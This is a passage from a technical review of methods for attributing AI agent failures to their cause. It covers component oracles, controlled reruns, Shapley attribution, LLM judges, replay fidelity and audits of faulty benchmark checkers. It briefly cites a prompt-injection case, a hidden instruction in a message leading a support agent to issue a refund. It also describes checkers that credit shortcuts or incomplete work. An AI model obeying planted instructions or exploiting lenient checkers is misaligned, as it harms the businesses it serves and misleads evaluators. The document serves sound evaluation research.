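CanTest attributes this failure to memory at step 11. Correcting the plan also makes the run succeed, but the planner only sent the robot out because memory had lost the earlier rooms. The rule works well here because the earlier error caused the later one.

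### Where the rule breaks down

Two failure-inducing errors can occur at the same step. Suppose perception misses the mirror at step 12, so the planner plans a route out of the room in the same step. Correcting either output makes the run succeed. The formula compares only step numbers, so it can't distinguish the two errors, even though Chen and colleagues assume that each failure has exactly one source. Testers can select the component that runs first, which here is perception. This works only if the planner runs again after perception is corrected. Chen and colleagues specify that the actions after step t change, but not whether the other components at step t run again.

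Some runs contain two errors that would each have caused a failure alone. Suppose the robot takes a long detour, reaches the bedroom with five steps left and doesn't recognise the mirror, which is eight steps away. If the tester corrects only the plan, the robot arrives early but still doesn't recognise the mirror. If the tester corrects only perception, the robot recognises the mirror but runs out of steps before reaching it. Neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so CanTest finds no cause.

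The tester could correct errors in pairs, but a run with 12 errors has 66 pairs, plus larger groups. Correcting whole components for the rest of the run is more practical, because four components have only 15 combinations. This method also handles a mistake that one component repeats at every step.

A replacement route from the full map can also make a failed run succeed by giving the robot knowledge it could not have had. The earliest-error rule makes this problem worse, because such a route can lead to success from almost any early step. If CanTest replaces a slightly inefficient plan at step 3, the robot may reach the mirror before its memory fails at step 11, and CanTest would attribute the failure to planning.

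An expert that knows only what the robot has seen avoids this problem. Testers can also insert the full-map route at a step where the robot's own plan was acceptable. If the run then succeeds too, the extra knowledge is probably the reason.

A nondeterministic agent may also succeed on a rerun for reasons unrelated to the correction. Suppose 30% of unedited reruns succeed, and the tester corrects four irrelevant errors separately, with one rerun for each. The chance that all four reruns fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so there is a 76% chance that at least one of the errors looks like a cause of the failure. With 12 irrelevant errors, the chance is 99%.

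CanTest's definition uses a single corrected run per error. If the agents were deterministic, repeating the correction would repair every failure attributed to the error. The repair rates were 81% to 97%, so chance may have affected some attributions.

### Repeated reruns with an unedited control

To separate the effect of a correction from chance, the tester can rerun the agent many times from the same step, both with the correction and with the original output (the unedited control). The table shows made-up results for the four errors in the mirror run, with 50 reruns of each kind.

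| Error | Success, unedited | Success, corrected | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, step 2 | 15 (30%) | 16 (32%) | 2 points | −16 to 20 |
| Memory, step 11 | 10 (20%) | 40 (80%) | 60 points | 44 to 76 |
| Planning, step 12 | 5 (10%) | 39 (78%) | 68 points | 54 to 82 |
| Decision, step 15 | 3 (6%) | 4 (8%) | 2 points | −8 to 12 |

The memory error is the earliest one whose correction clearly helps. The control has to start from the same step as the correction because the robot's chance of recovery falls as the run goes on. Comparing the rate after correcting the decision (8%) with the unedited rate from step 2 (30%) would wrongly suggest that the correction did harm.

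This comparison takes 400 reruns for four errors. Testers can reduce this number by starting with a few reruns per error and continuing only with the errors that look promising, as long as they base the final estimate on new reruns.

### Comparing outcome distributions

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method that needs no reference outputs. It keeps the run as recorded up to step k, has the same model choose again at that step, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. Since the model receives no new information, the result can't come from knowledge the agent lacked. The software can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from step k onward.

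When the robot chooses again at one step, it also chooses again at every later step. Suppose a wrong turn at step 10 caused the run to fail, and the robot makes that turn half the time. Rerunning from any step up to 10, even step 2, succeeds about half the time because the robot makes the choice at step 10 again. Rerunning from step 11 never succeeds.

Shah selects the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. CanTest instead selects the earliest error. This is reasonable if a control rerun without edits has already ruled out errors that seem to matter only because rerunning gave later steps another chance.

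In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and issues it. The step that calls the refund tool only carries out a decision made in the previous step, so the previous step is the point of commitment.

This approach can't find an error that the agent always makes. If the robot's vision model never recognises a certain mirror, choosing again at any step changes nothing. Replacing the model's label with a reference output would reveal the error.

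To account for interactions between steps, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. The calculation starts with the agent choosing again at every step, then restores the recorded actions one at a time. It measures how much each restored action raises the probability of failure and averages that increase over the possible orders of restoring the actions.

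The table applies this to two steps that went wrong in the recorded run. When the agent chooses again at either step, it goes wrong 30% of the time.

| | Failure requires both errors | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, choosing again at both steps | 9% | 51% |
| Failure rate, keeping one recorded error | 30% | 100% |
| Failure rate, keeping both | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value of each step | 45.5 points | 24.5 points |

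In the first case, each step has a Shapley value of ½ × [(30 − 9) + (100 − 30)] = 45.5 points. Choosing again at either step while keeping the other error would lower the failure rate by 70 points. The two effects add up to 140 points, but the two errors together raise the failure rate by only 91. In the second case, the same single-step test would show no effect, as with the robot that took a detour and then missed the mirror. In both cases, the Shapley values add up to the total increase in the failure rate.

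Shah tested the first case on an artificial model and obtained 44 and 45 points. All the tests with known answers used small artificial models like this one, so the method's accuracy on real agents is unknown. The number of combinations grows quickly as the run gets longer, and the software can only sample them.

### Reading the transcript

In most research on failure attribution, an LLM judge reads the transcript and names the step responsible. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of that step. A step is a decisive error if replacing its action with a feasible correct one would make the run succeed, and the root cause is the earliest such step. This is close to CanTest's rule, but a judge that only reads the transcript has to predict how the corrected run would go.

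Who&When, an early benchmark for this task from 2025, contains failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, in which people labelled the agent and step responsible. The best method at the time found the right step in only about 14% of cases. TRAIL, also from 2025, has more detailed labels for reasoning, planning and execution errors. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that long-context models did poorly on TRAIL too.

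Who&When is difficult partly because of its labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of its cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 7% of the 14 uncertain cases and 53% of the other 15.

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) exactly replays the start of a successful run and then injects an error, so the faulty step is known. It has 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks.

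However, injected errors can leave traces that reveal their location. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), the judges GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the benchmark's 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. A simple word-based classifier found it in every run, even though it scored each step without seeing the others. It couldn't have detected contradictions between steps, such as the agent declaring a book ready to be placed when an earlier step showed that it hadn't found the book.

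ALFAgent's runs had a second clue to the error's location: the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored nearly 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most nine points.

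Judges may therefore do well on injected errors but be unable to diagnose ordinary failures. The AFTraj benchmark contains both kinds, and the judge has to name the first faulty turn as the run unfolds. The table shows how often three methods named the correct turn.

| Type of failure | Classifier that reads one turn at a time | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% | 63.9% |
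| Natural failures (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 have the same overall score only because of the proportion of injected errors in the test. On natural failures, the two LLMs were right slightly more than half the time. The natural failures also came mostly from different types of task than the injected errors, which may explain some of the difference between the first two rows.

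Some methods train a model to attribute failures. Jin and colleagues use the internal activations of an LLM as it reads the transcript, and report better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks, including both versions of Who&When. *AgenTracer* (2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters on failures labelled through replay and injected faults. The model outperformed much larger general models on the original Who&When by up to 18%. Humans labelled the failures in that test, so the model is less likely to have succeeded only by recognising traces of injection.

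A judge can also investigate a failure before it answers. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested how well judges attributed failures on a software-engineering benchmark, and let some of them run code and tests. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, reached a kappa of 0.83 with human labels, compared with 0.93 between the human annotators. Being able to run code helped some models more than others.

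### Testing a suspected cause by intervention

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, combines a judge with an experiment. An LLM divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task and proposes a cause for each. It then edits the plan or an instruction that the coordinating agent sent to another agent, and the run resumes from a saved checkpoint just before the edit. Each edit gets three runs, which can have four outcomes:

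- Validated: at least two runs succeed.
- Partially validated: fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents follow the edit and make clear progress.
- Refuted: the agents follow the edit in at least two runs, without clear progress.
- Inconclusive: anything else, usually because the agents didn't follow the edit.

The table shows the results for agents based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

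| Tasks | Causes tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the judge had blamed the web-browsing agent for not finding a file that it had already opened. The agent followed the instruction to open the file, and the run still failed. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

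The validation standard doesn't account for how often the run would have succeeded without the edit. If 30% of unedited reruns succeeded, an edit with no effect would pass validation 22% of the time. Rerunning the unedited runs as a control would show how many of the validated causes are real.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) tests the steps of a failed run directly, without first asking a judge which step is suspect. An LLM proposes three small corrections for each step, and the step counts as a cause if any of them makes the run succeed. These corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), with repair rates ranging from 21.9% on difficult web-search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics.

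Most of these repairs were only predicted to work. Bonagiri and colleagues reran the corrected code on programming tasks, but on the other three benchmarks an LLM predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. A manual check of 51 repairs on the two web benchmarks confirmed 45. A step also counts as a cause if any of three corrections is judged to work, which raises the chance that a mistaken prediction will implicate the wrong step.

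The method can also supply information the agent lacked, because the LLM that writes the corrections is given the right answer. Its instructions forbid it to use the answer directly. When the LLM wasn't given the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on the web-search questions, but didn't fall on mathematics or programming.

The published results for the two approaches measure different things.

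| Approach | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Who&When, 2025 | Naming the step that people labelled | About 14% at best |
| Three judges on ALFAgent runs | Naming the step with the injected error | 56% to 59% |
| DoVer | At least two of three edited runs succeed | 15% to 35% of proposed causes |
| CausalFlow | Any of three corrections succeeds, mostly by prediction | 22% to 52% of failures |

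DoVer's judge may identify the right cause of a failure, but the agents may be unable to carry out the correction, so a low rate for an intervention method doesn't mean that its diagnoses are usually wrong. Intervention also requires checkpoints. The published Who&When logs contain only messages, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again.

### Why a replay can mislead

Intervention assumes the tester can restore the run exactly as it was at the chosen step. Two studies from November 2026 tested this by replaying recorded or scripted actions, with no model making decisions.

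Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They restored each snapshot five times with the original run's random seed and ran the same scripted actions. The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

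The snapshots had not recorded how far the live run had advanced through the sequence of random numbers that determines which tool calls fail, so each restored copy started the sequence from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored this position, all 24 states matched the live run.

A tester who only compares restored copies with each other would miss this problem. The final score wouldn't reveal it either, because the script retried failed calls and ended with the same result every time. A real agent might change its plan after a failed call, but the study didn't measure this.

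In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A run qualified only if its printed output, database changes and task verdict all matched the original in two separate replays. Only 42 runs qualified when the random seed was set once at the start, but 68 did when it was reset before every interaction. The table shows the counts under less strict checks.

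| What must match | Seed set once | Seed reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the 26-run difference comes from printed text. In 25 runs, the first mismatch was only in the expiry time of a login token. Four other runs had real differences in the database, even though their output and verdict matched.

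The strict check also excludes most of the longest runs when the seed is set only once. Four of the 24 longest qualified, compared with 21 when Liu and Lu reset the seed. A study of failures that kept only the 42 runs would therefore contain few long ones, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

However, resetting the seed can change how a replay responds to a correction, even when the replay passes all the checks with and without resets. In one run that qualified under both settings, the agent logged in 20 times and received the same token each time with resets, but 20 different tokens without them. Liu and Lu then continued both replays with a program that logged out and tried to add a playlist using the token from the first login. This worked without resets, but with them the logout had cancelled the token and the app refused the request.

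Testers should therefore measure how closely an unedited replay matches the live run before they interpret an edited one. If an exact match is impossible because the agent uses a hosted model whose output varies, they can compare success rates over many unedited reruns instead. Shah notes that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed can repeat its output exactly.

### Four ways of altering an agent's history

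A tester may suspect that something in an agent's history, such as an old mistake or the length of the record, caused a failure. To check this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the environment at a chosen step, changing only the history the agent sees, and comparing how it continues with and without the change. They distinguish four kinds of change.

| Change | What the tester does | Example for the household robot |
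|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Repairs the errors in the record | Restore the lost entries for the kitchen and hallway |
| Provenance swap | Keeps the words but attributes them to another source | Present the robot's note "no mirror here" as a tool's report |
| Placebo history | Substitutes harmless content of the same length | Replace the record with an equally long one of uneventful rooms |
| Counterfactual injection | Adds an error, an outdated value or a summary | Add a false entry that the robot has already searched the bedroom |

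A placebo history helps the tester separate the effect of the record's content from the effect of its length. The source of a statement can matter as much as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when it came from their own earlier reasoning.

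Changing the history alone doesn't undo what the error did to the environment. If the robot has already walked into the wrong room, removing the wrong turn from the history leaves a record that doesn't match the robot's actual location. To measure the full effect of the error, the tester has to restart from before it happened, or change the history and the environment together.

### Testing a cause on new tasks

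*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed cause without replaying the failed run. An LLM first writes an explanation covering the mistake, where it occurred, what triggered it and how to correct it. The LLM then builds new tasks, called siblings, that share the trigger but differ in other ways, such as subject, data or file format.

For example, an agent might analyse a table but stop before saving the required report. A sibling could require it to query a database and save the result in another format. For the household robot, the proposed trigger might be a mirror seen at an angle through a doorway, and the siblings would include mirrors seen this way in other buildings.

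The same agent attempts each sibling three times, and an LLM judge decides whether the original mistake recurs. A sibling counts once, no matter how many of its attempts show the mistake. An explanation with at least three siblings gets one of three verdicts. ProbeAgent tested 119 of its 239 explanations within its budget.

| Result | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs in at least two-thirds of siblings | Agent behaviour | 20 |
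| Recurs in some, but fewer than two-thirds | Weak | 26 |
| Never recurs | Task-specific | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings | Unverified | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings never recurred. A developer who changed the agent after reading one transcript might often be fixing a problem that rarely comes up again. However, a mistake that doesn't recur may still have caused the original failure. It may be rare or depend on a task feature that the siblings didn't preserve.

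An explanation can get the verdict "agent behaviour" even if the agent makes the mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. An agent that makes a mistake in 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of making it at least once in three attempts at a sibling. With three siblings, the explanation then has a 73% chance of getting this verdict.

Recurrence also doesn't prove that the proposed trigger causes the failure. An agent that forgets to save files in every kind of task would make the same mistake in the sibling tasks, whatever trigger the tester proposed. Testers can check for this by adding similar tasks without the trigger. If the robot misses mirrors just as often when it faces them directly, the angle isn't the cause.

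## Testing the oracles themselves

An oracle can be wrong, and a developer who trusts a faulty one may repair the wrong component. To measure how often an oracle is wrong, testers need outputs whose correctness they have established independently. The published evaluation of CanTest includes little evidence of this kind.

### How CanTest searches for failures

Chen and colleagues tested three navigation agents, ApexNav, MGDM and Mem2Ego, in the Habitat simulator. An LLM writes each test instruction from the names of a room and an object in the building. CanTest runs the agent and then scores the instruction:

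F = F_fail + λ × F_error

Here F_fail is 1 if the run failed, and F_error is the error score of the component that CanTest blames, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weight λ is the average number of failures found per component, divided by the number found for the blamed component. If CanTest has found 60 memory failures and the average is 40, λ for memory is 2/3. Successful runs score 0. (The paper's text gives F_fail the opposite values, but its algorithm fits the version here.)

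CanTest makes new instructions by changing existing ones, and it is more likely to pick those with high scores. It usually changes only the target object if the score is high, for instance from the mirror to the bed in the same room, and usually switches to a different room if the score is low.

The baselines were random instructions and two existing testing methods, BehAVExplor and VLATest. The table shows how many failures CanTest found for each component and the totals for VLATest, the best baseline.

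| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision | CanTest total | VLATest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 72.2 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 59.5 | 250.5 | 203.1 |
| MGDM | 74.7 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 244.8 | 198.3 |
| Mem2Ego | 61.4 | 42.8 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 233.7 | 174.8 |

CanTest found 23% to 34% more failures than VLATest and more than three times as many as random instructions. The counts are probably averages over repeated searches, since they aren't whole numbers, but Chen and colleagues don't report how much the counts varied between searches.

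Mem2Ego, which its developers built around a better memory, has the fewest memory failures. This is weak evidence for the memory oracle, and the same pattern appears with random instructions.

To compare the methods by component, Chen and colleagues added CanTest's oracles and attribution to the baselines. The same oracles therefore score every method and guide CanTest's search, which can inflate CanTest's counts. For example, CanTest may wrongly attribute a failure to planning when the expert's full map shows where the target is but the robot had no way to know. It then gives the instruction a high score and generates similar ones, which raises its count of planning failures.

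The overall comparison may have the same problem. The component counts add up to totals that exactly reproduce the published gains over VLATest. Either CanTest assigned a single cause to every failure, or the comparison left out failures to which it couldn't assign one, such as runs with two independent causes.

In an ablation, Chen and colleagues removed F_fail, F_error or both from the score. Each version found fewer failures than the full method, and removing either term alone had about the same effect. The error scores therefore help the search, but they could help even if they were inaccurate, for example by spreading the tests more evenly across components.

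The researchers also sorted 100 failures that CanTest found on ApexNav, and 100 that the best baseline found, into eight types. CanTest's sample contained all eight, while the baseline's had no loops and no cases where the agent confused the order of landmarks. This is weak evidence that CanTest finds more varied failures, because a type that makes up 2% of failures has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

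Each of the eight types belongs to one component, so comparing the researchers' labels with CanTest's attributions would have measured CanTest's accuracy directly. However, Chen and colleagues report only which types appeared.

### What the repair rates show

The main evidence that the oracles are accurate is that reference outputs repaired 81.30% to 96.69% of the failures, depending on the agent and component.

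High rates are partly a result of CanTest's design, which attributes a failure to an error only after the same replacement has made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rates are lower for perception, memory and planning because errors there spread to later steps. That might explain why the rates differ between components, but not why a repair that worked once would fail the next time.

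Chance is one possible explanation for some of the repairs. Suppose unedited reruns succeed 30% of the time, and correcting a true cause always works. A repair rate of 84% would then mean that about 77% of the attributions were correct, because 0.77 × 100% + 0.23 × 30% is about 84%.

The repair rate also barely reflects how often an oracle raises false alarms. An oracle that rejected every output could have just as high a repair rate, because CanTest would try replacing every output and keep only the replacements that worked. Errors that the oracle misses don't affect the rate either, because CanTest never tries to correct them.

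A successful repair also doesn't show that the original output was wrong, since the reference may contain information that the robot couldn't have had. Chen and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the oracles, or how often the oracles reject outputs in successful runs.

### Human labels for each component

A direct test is to have people label a random sample of each component's outputs without seeing the oracle's verdicts. The sample has to include outputs that the oracle accepted, because otherwise it won't reveal errors that the oracle missed. For the same reason, people who check a memory reference should look for missing facts, which HaluMem's annotators did not do.

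It also helps to include some answers known to be wrong, because otherwise an annotator who accepts everything would seem perfect. To test ProbeAgent's descriptions of agent failures, Huang and colleagues paired each of 30 failures with its assigned description and a similar one that belonged to other failures. Two annotators judged every pairing. Together they accepted the assigned description in 54 of 60 judgments and rejected the alternative in 50 of 60.

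People can usually judge if a label or a memory record is wrong, but they find it much harder to tell from a transcript which error caused a failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate steps of failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each step. They compared the results with the mistakes that four LLM judges had marked. For 66% of the marked mistakes, the estimated chance of success did not drop at that step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Human readers may do better, but they too can mistake something that merely accompanied a failure for its cause. Testers should therefore check the oracles against labels, but check claims about what caused a failure by rerunning the agent.

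### Planting an error in one component

Testers can also insert errors at known locations. They take a successful run, change one component's output at one step, and record which oracle flags an error. For example, they might change one word in the household robot's perception report, from "mirror" to "window".

The prompts in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) illustrate several useful controls. An LLM makes the smallest edit that introduces a given error, while keeping the text fluent and leaving unrelated content unchanged. In a separate condition, only the style of the output changes, so an oracle that flags the change is raising a false alarm. When the experimenters disable a component, the model that checks for missing output is not told which one.

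Each altered run also needs an unaltered run of the same task for comparison, as in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026). Otherwise, testers may credit an oracle with finding the planted error when it responded to an error the agent made on its own.

Testers should keep planted errors that turn out to be harmless, because an oracle should reject those too. According to Jin and colleagues, the Who&When Pro benchmark keeps only errors that turn a success into a failure. This suits a test of failure attribution, but it would leave out a harmless error, such as a cabinet mislabelled as a refrigerator on the way to the mirror.

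A planted error can also lead to real errors in other components. Suppose the tester changes "door open" to "door closed" in the robot's perception. A plan that avoids the door is reasonable if the robot never sees the door again, but it is a new error if the robot sees the open door before it plans.

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the tools of customer-service agents and analysed 1,191 runs. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used that information in only 17 of these runs. Automated analysis could detect that an agent had relied on a fault, but could not reliably find the step where it first did so.

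The table shows invented results for 400 failed runs. Each run has an error planted in one component, with 100 runs per component. The method being tested attributes each failure to one component.

| Planted in | Reported: perception | Reported: memory | Reported: planning | Reported: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 70 | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Memory | 4 | 80 | 14 | 2 |
| Planning | 2 | 5 | 88 | 5 |
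| Decision | 1 | 1 | 8 | 90 |

The diagonal contains the correct reports, so accuracy is (70 + 80 + 88 + 90) / 400 = 82%. The other cells show leakage, where the method attributes one component's error to another. In 51 of the 72 wrong reports, it attributes an earlier component's error to a later one. The most common mistake is reporting a perception error as a memory error, which could happen if the memory oracle rejects records that faithfully store a wrong label.

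Each column shows how far to trust a report that names that component. The method attributed 108 failures to memory, and 80 of those attributions (74%) were correct. But this percentage depends on planting the same number of errors in each component. If perception caused 55% of real failures and each of the other components caused 15%, the method would attribute 25% of failures to memory, and fewer than half of those attributions would be correct.

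A real table also needs a column for failures for which the method finds no cause. Even with 100 errors per component, the results are imprecise. For example, the 70% for perception has a 95% interval of about 60% to 78%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the word-based classifier that Xu and Gao tested.

### Successful runs and a second reference

Applying the oracles to successful runs is an easy way to look for false alarms, because it requires no replacements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of multi-agent systems in which one type of error that researchers used to explain failures also appeared often in successful runs.

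An alarm in a successful run may be correct, since a robot can mislabel a cabinet and still reach the mirror. People therefore need to check a sample of the alarms. If the oracle rejects 8% of outputs and people agree with a quarter of those rejections, then about 6% of all outputs are false alarms. The false alarm rate may be higher in failed runs, which are often longer and contain more unusual situations.

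Testers can check the reference by comparing it with one from an independent source. For perception, they could compare the image-annotation model's labels with the labels supplied with the scanned buildings, which CanTest already uses to write its instructions. The supplied labels also contain mistakes, so a person would have to settle the disagreements. For planning, testers could use a second route planner that knows only what the robot has seen to find out how many alarms depend on the full map.

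### Checking a checker before use

ProbeAgent generates its own test tasks, so it has to verify each task's success checker before relying on it. Huang and colleagues test that the checker passes a reference solution and fails an agent that does nothing. They also confirm that the checker's source is available to inspect. A separate LLM then reads the task and checker, looking for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

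The two tests rejected 349 of 1,451 candidate versions. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the 1,102 that had passed both. Its most common finding, in 565 versions, was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. The tests can't detect shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor the idle agent uses one. In 323 versions the checker didn't test the requested outcome, and in 255 it required something that wasn't in the instructions.

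Huang and colleagues examined 20 accepted tasks by hand and found a wrong expected answer in one and ambiguous format requirements in five others. The reviewer used the same model as the program that built the tasks, so the two may miss the same faults.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) add stricter tests. They create nearly correct results, for example by removing an agent's last change to a database or multiplying one number in a file by 1.1. They also remove individual checks from a checker to see whether any test case reveals that a check is missing. If none does, the test cases are too weak to show that the check works.

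An LLM read the checkers for faults. When tested, it reported nothing on a correct checker and found the fault planted in another. But in a larger audit, a second LLM upheld only 158 of the first LLM's 723 findings, so its reports need confirmation.

The same tests work for component oracles. For example, a memory oracle should accept a reworded version of a correct record, but reject an empty record or the correct record with one visited room removed.

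### Faulty checkers in published benchmarks

Recent audits show that checks of task success are often wrong, even though they are simpler than most component oracles. Attribution also relies on these checks to tell whether a replacement has worked.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited 142 tasks from three simulated robot benchmarks and found 61 defects in the checkers of 49 tasks. Forty of the defects let incomplete work pass, and the other 21 caused correct work to fail. One checker gave credit for shaking a bottle when the robot had only lifted it 3 cm. Another counted an object as placed on a stand once the robot had sent the command to open its gripper, while it still held the object 21 cm above the stand.

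A scripted expert that completes the task can't expose checker defects that appear only when an agent stops halfway or uses another valid method. To find them, Song and colleagues had an LLM compare each instruction with the checker's code, then built in the simulator the situations where the LLM suspected the checker would be wrong. The checker behaved as the LLM had predicted in 183 cases, but a review of the rendered images rejected about two-thirds of them. Two people confirmed all 61 remaining defects.

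Repairing the checkers changed up to 9.1% of their verdicts on an agent. The agents' rankings stayed the same, but some single-task results changed greatly. One agent's success rate at pressing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because the old checker had counted a success when the gripper stopped above the bell.

Zhang and colleagues audited six other benchmarks by running wrong or altered solutions through the official checkers. For Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the table counts only tasks whose reference solution worked in their setup.

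| Benchmark | Tasks | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a nearly correct run; in 24 more, comparing the databases doesn't rule out doing nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference solution with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
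| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accept a defective result |

MCP-Atlas uses an LLM judge, and the changed verdicts occurred at temperature zero. Most of the faults in programmed checkers made them too lenient. Checkers written by LLMs may instead be too strict. The ones that the Veritas system wrote for Terminal-Bench rejected the idle agent on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

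*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible or broken. One of those seven tasks was to find the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on WorkArena to five of 23 on WebArena. Because the sample contained only recorded failures, it can't show how often the checkers pass agents that failed.

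Reading the code alone can miss faults too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) also examines agents' runs, which can reveal faults such as a checker rejecting a correct answer because it is in a different order. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits a medical benchmark in which a tool reports saving a record but never saves it, and the grader relies on that report.

### What to report with each oracle

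An evaluator who publishes results from a component oracle should report the following:

- Where the reference comes from, and whether it contains information that the agent couldn't have had.
- The exact rule for rejecting an output, including any threshold, and the version and prompt of any LLM judge.
- Sensitivity and specificity for each component, with the raw counts. The evaluator should also describe who labelled the outputs and how often they agreed.
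- The full table of planted against reported components, including missed errors, and how the evaluator planted the errors.
- The share of outputs the oracle rejects in successful runs, and how many of those rejections people confirmed.
- The repair rate next to the success rate of unedited reruns, and the number of failures for which the method found no cause.
- How closely an unedited replay matches the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose making this a standard part of any claim about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour.
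- Whether the oracle helped choose the test cases. If it did, the evaluator should also give results for randomly chosen ones.
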